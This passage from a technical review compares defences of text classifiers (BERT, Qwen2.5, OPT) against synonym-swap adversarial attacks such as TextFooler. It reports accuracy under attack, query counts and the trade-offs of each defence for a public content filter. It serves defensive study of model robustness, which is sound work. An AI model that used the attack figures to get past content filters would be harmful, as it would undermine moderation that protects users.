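None of these papers tests SemRoDe against PuRe or the growth bounds. SemRoDe and PuRe both have results for BERT-base on MR under TextFooler, but undefended BERT keeps 5.4% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' set-up and 13.8% in that of Formento and colleagues, so their attacks or models differ too much for the scores to rank the defences. SemRoDe and the growth bounds have no dataset in common. RanMASK and SemRoDe both have BERT results on AG News, but the undefended models differ by 11 points.

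Wang and colleagues tested SAFER and PuRe under the same attacks. On MR, SAFER kept 10.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with PuRe's 25.9%. However, they may have tested a weakened version of SAFER. They report that it predicted as fast as an ordinary model, which is hard to reconcile with averaging over many copies of the input.

For a public content filter, SAFER's certificate has limited value because users can type words outside the table. Averaging over 100 copies of each message would also require 100 million model runs a day for a million messages. Alignment suits this filter better if the developer can train the encoder and accepts measured robustness without a guarantee. PuRe is easier to try first, and a developer could add an alignment term to it, though neither paper tests the combination. Smoothing makes more sense when the vocabulary is controlled, or when a wrong decision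 is serious enough to justify many model runs per text.

### Larger language models

Large generative models can also classify text, either after fine-tuning or by following a prompt. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list synonym swapping among the known attacks on these models and note that replacing a word in a prompt with a synonym can drastically change the output.

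Wang and colleagues tested only models below one billion parameters, and at this scale a newer and larger model was no harder to attack. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a generative model with 494 million parameters, had 93.5% clean accuracy on SST-2 after fine-tuning but only 5.7% under TextFooler. BERT-base, with 109 million parameters, had 6.3% accuracy under the same attack.

PuRe helped Qwen2.5 very little. Accuracy under TextFooler rose to 9.1%, and accuracy under PWWS stayed at 16.9%. Removing three directions instead of one raised these figures to 13.2% and 21.9%, with 91.2% clean accuracy. Removing five lowered clean accuracy to 87.6% and gave almost no further gain in accuracy under attack.

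Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks affect more directions of the feature space in generative models than in models trained to fill in masked words, but their other results don't fit this division well. Two small generative models from the OPT family gained 9 and 12 points under TextFooler, while RoBERTa-large, a masked model, gained only 6. It is therefore hard to predict how such a defence would affect a model with seven billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues leave the question open.

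Formento and colleagues did not explore generative models, and none of the other studies here applies distribution alignment to one. In principle, the method should work if a developer fine-tunes the model with a classification layer, because the input to that layer can serve as the feature vector. Generating the attacked texts would take more computation. At TextFooler's average of 166 queries per MR text, attacking 850 texts takes about 141,000 runs of the model.

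A developer who can only query a model through a company's interface can't use alignment, because they can't change the model's weights. PuRe has the same limitation. SAFER needs only the predicted labels, so the developer could use it with such a model, but would have to pay to query the model on every copy of the text.
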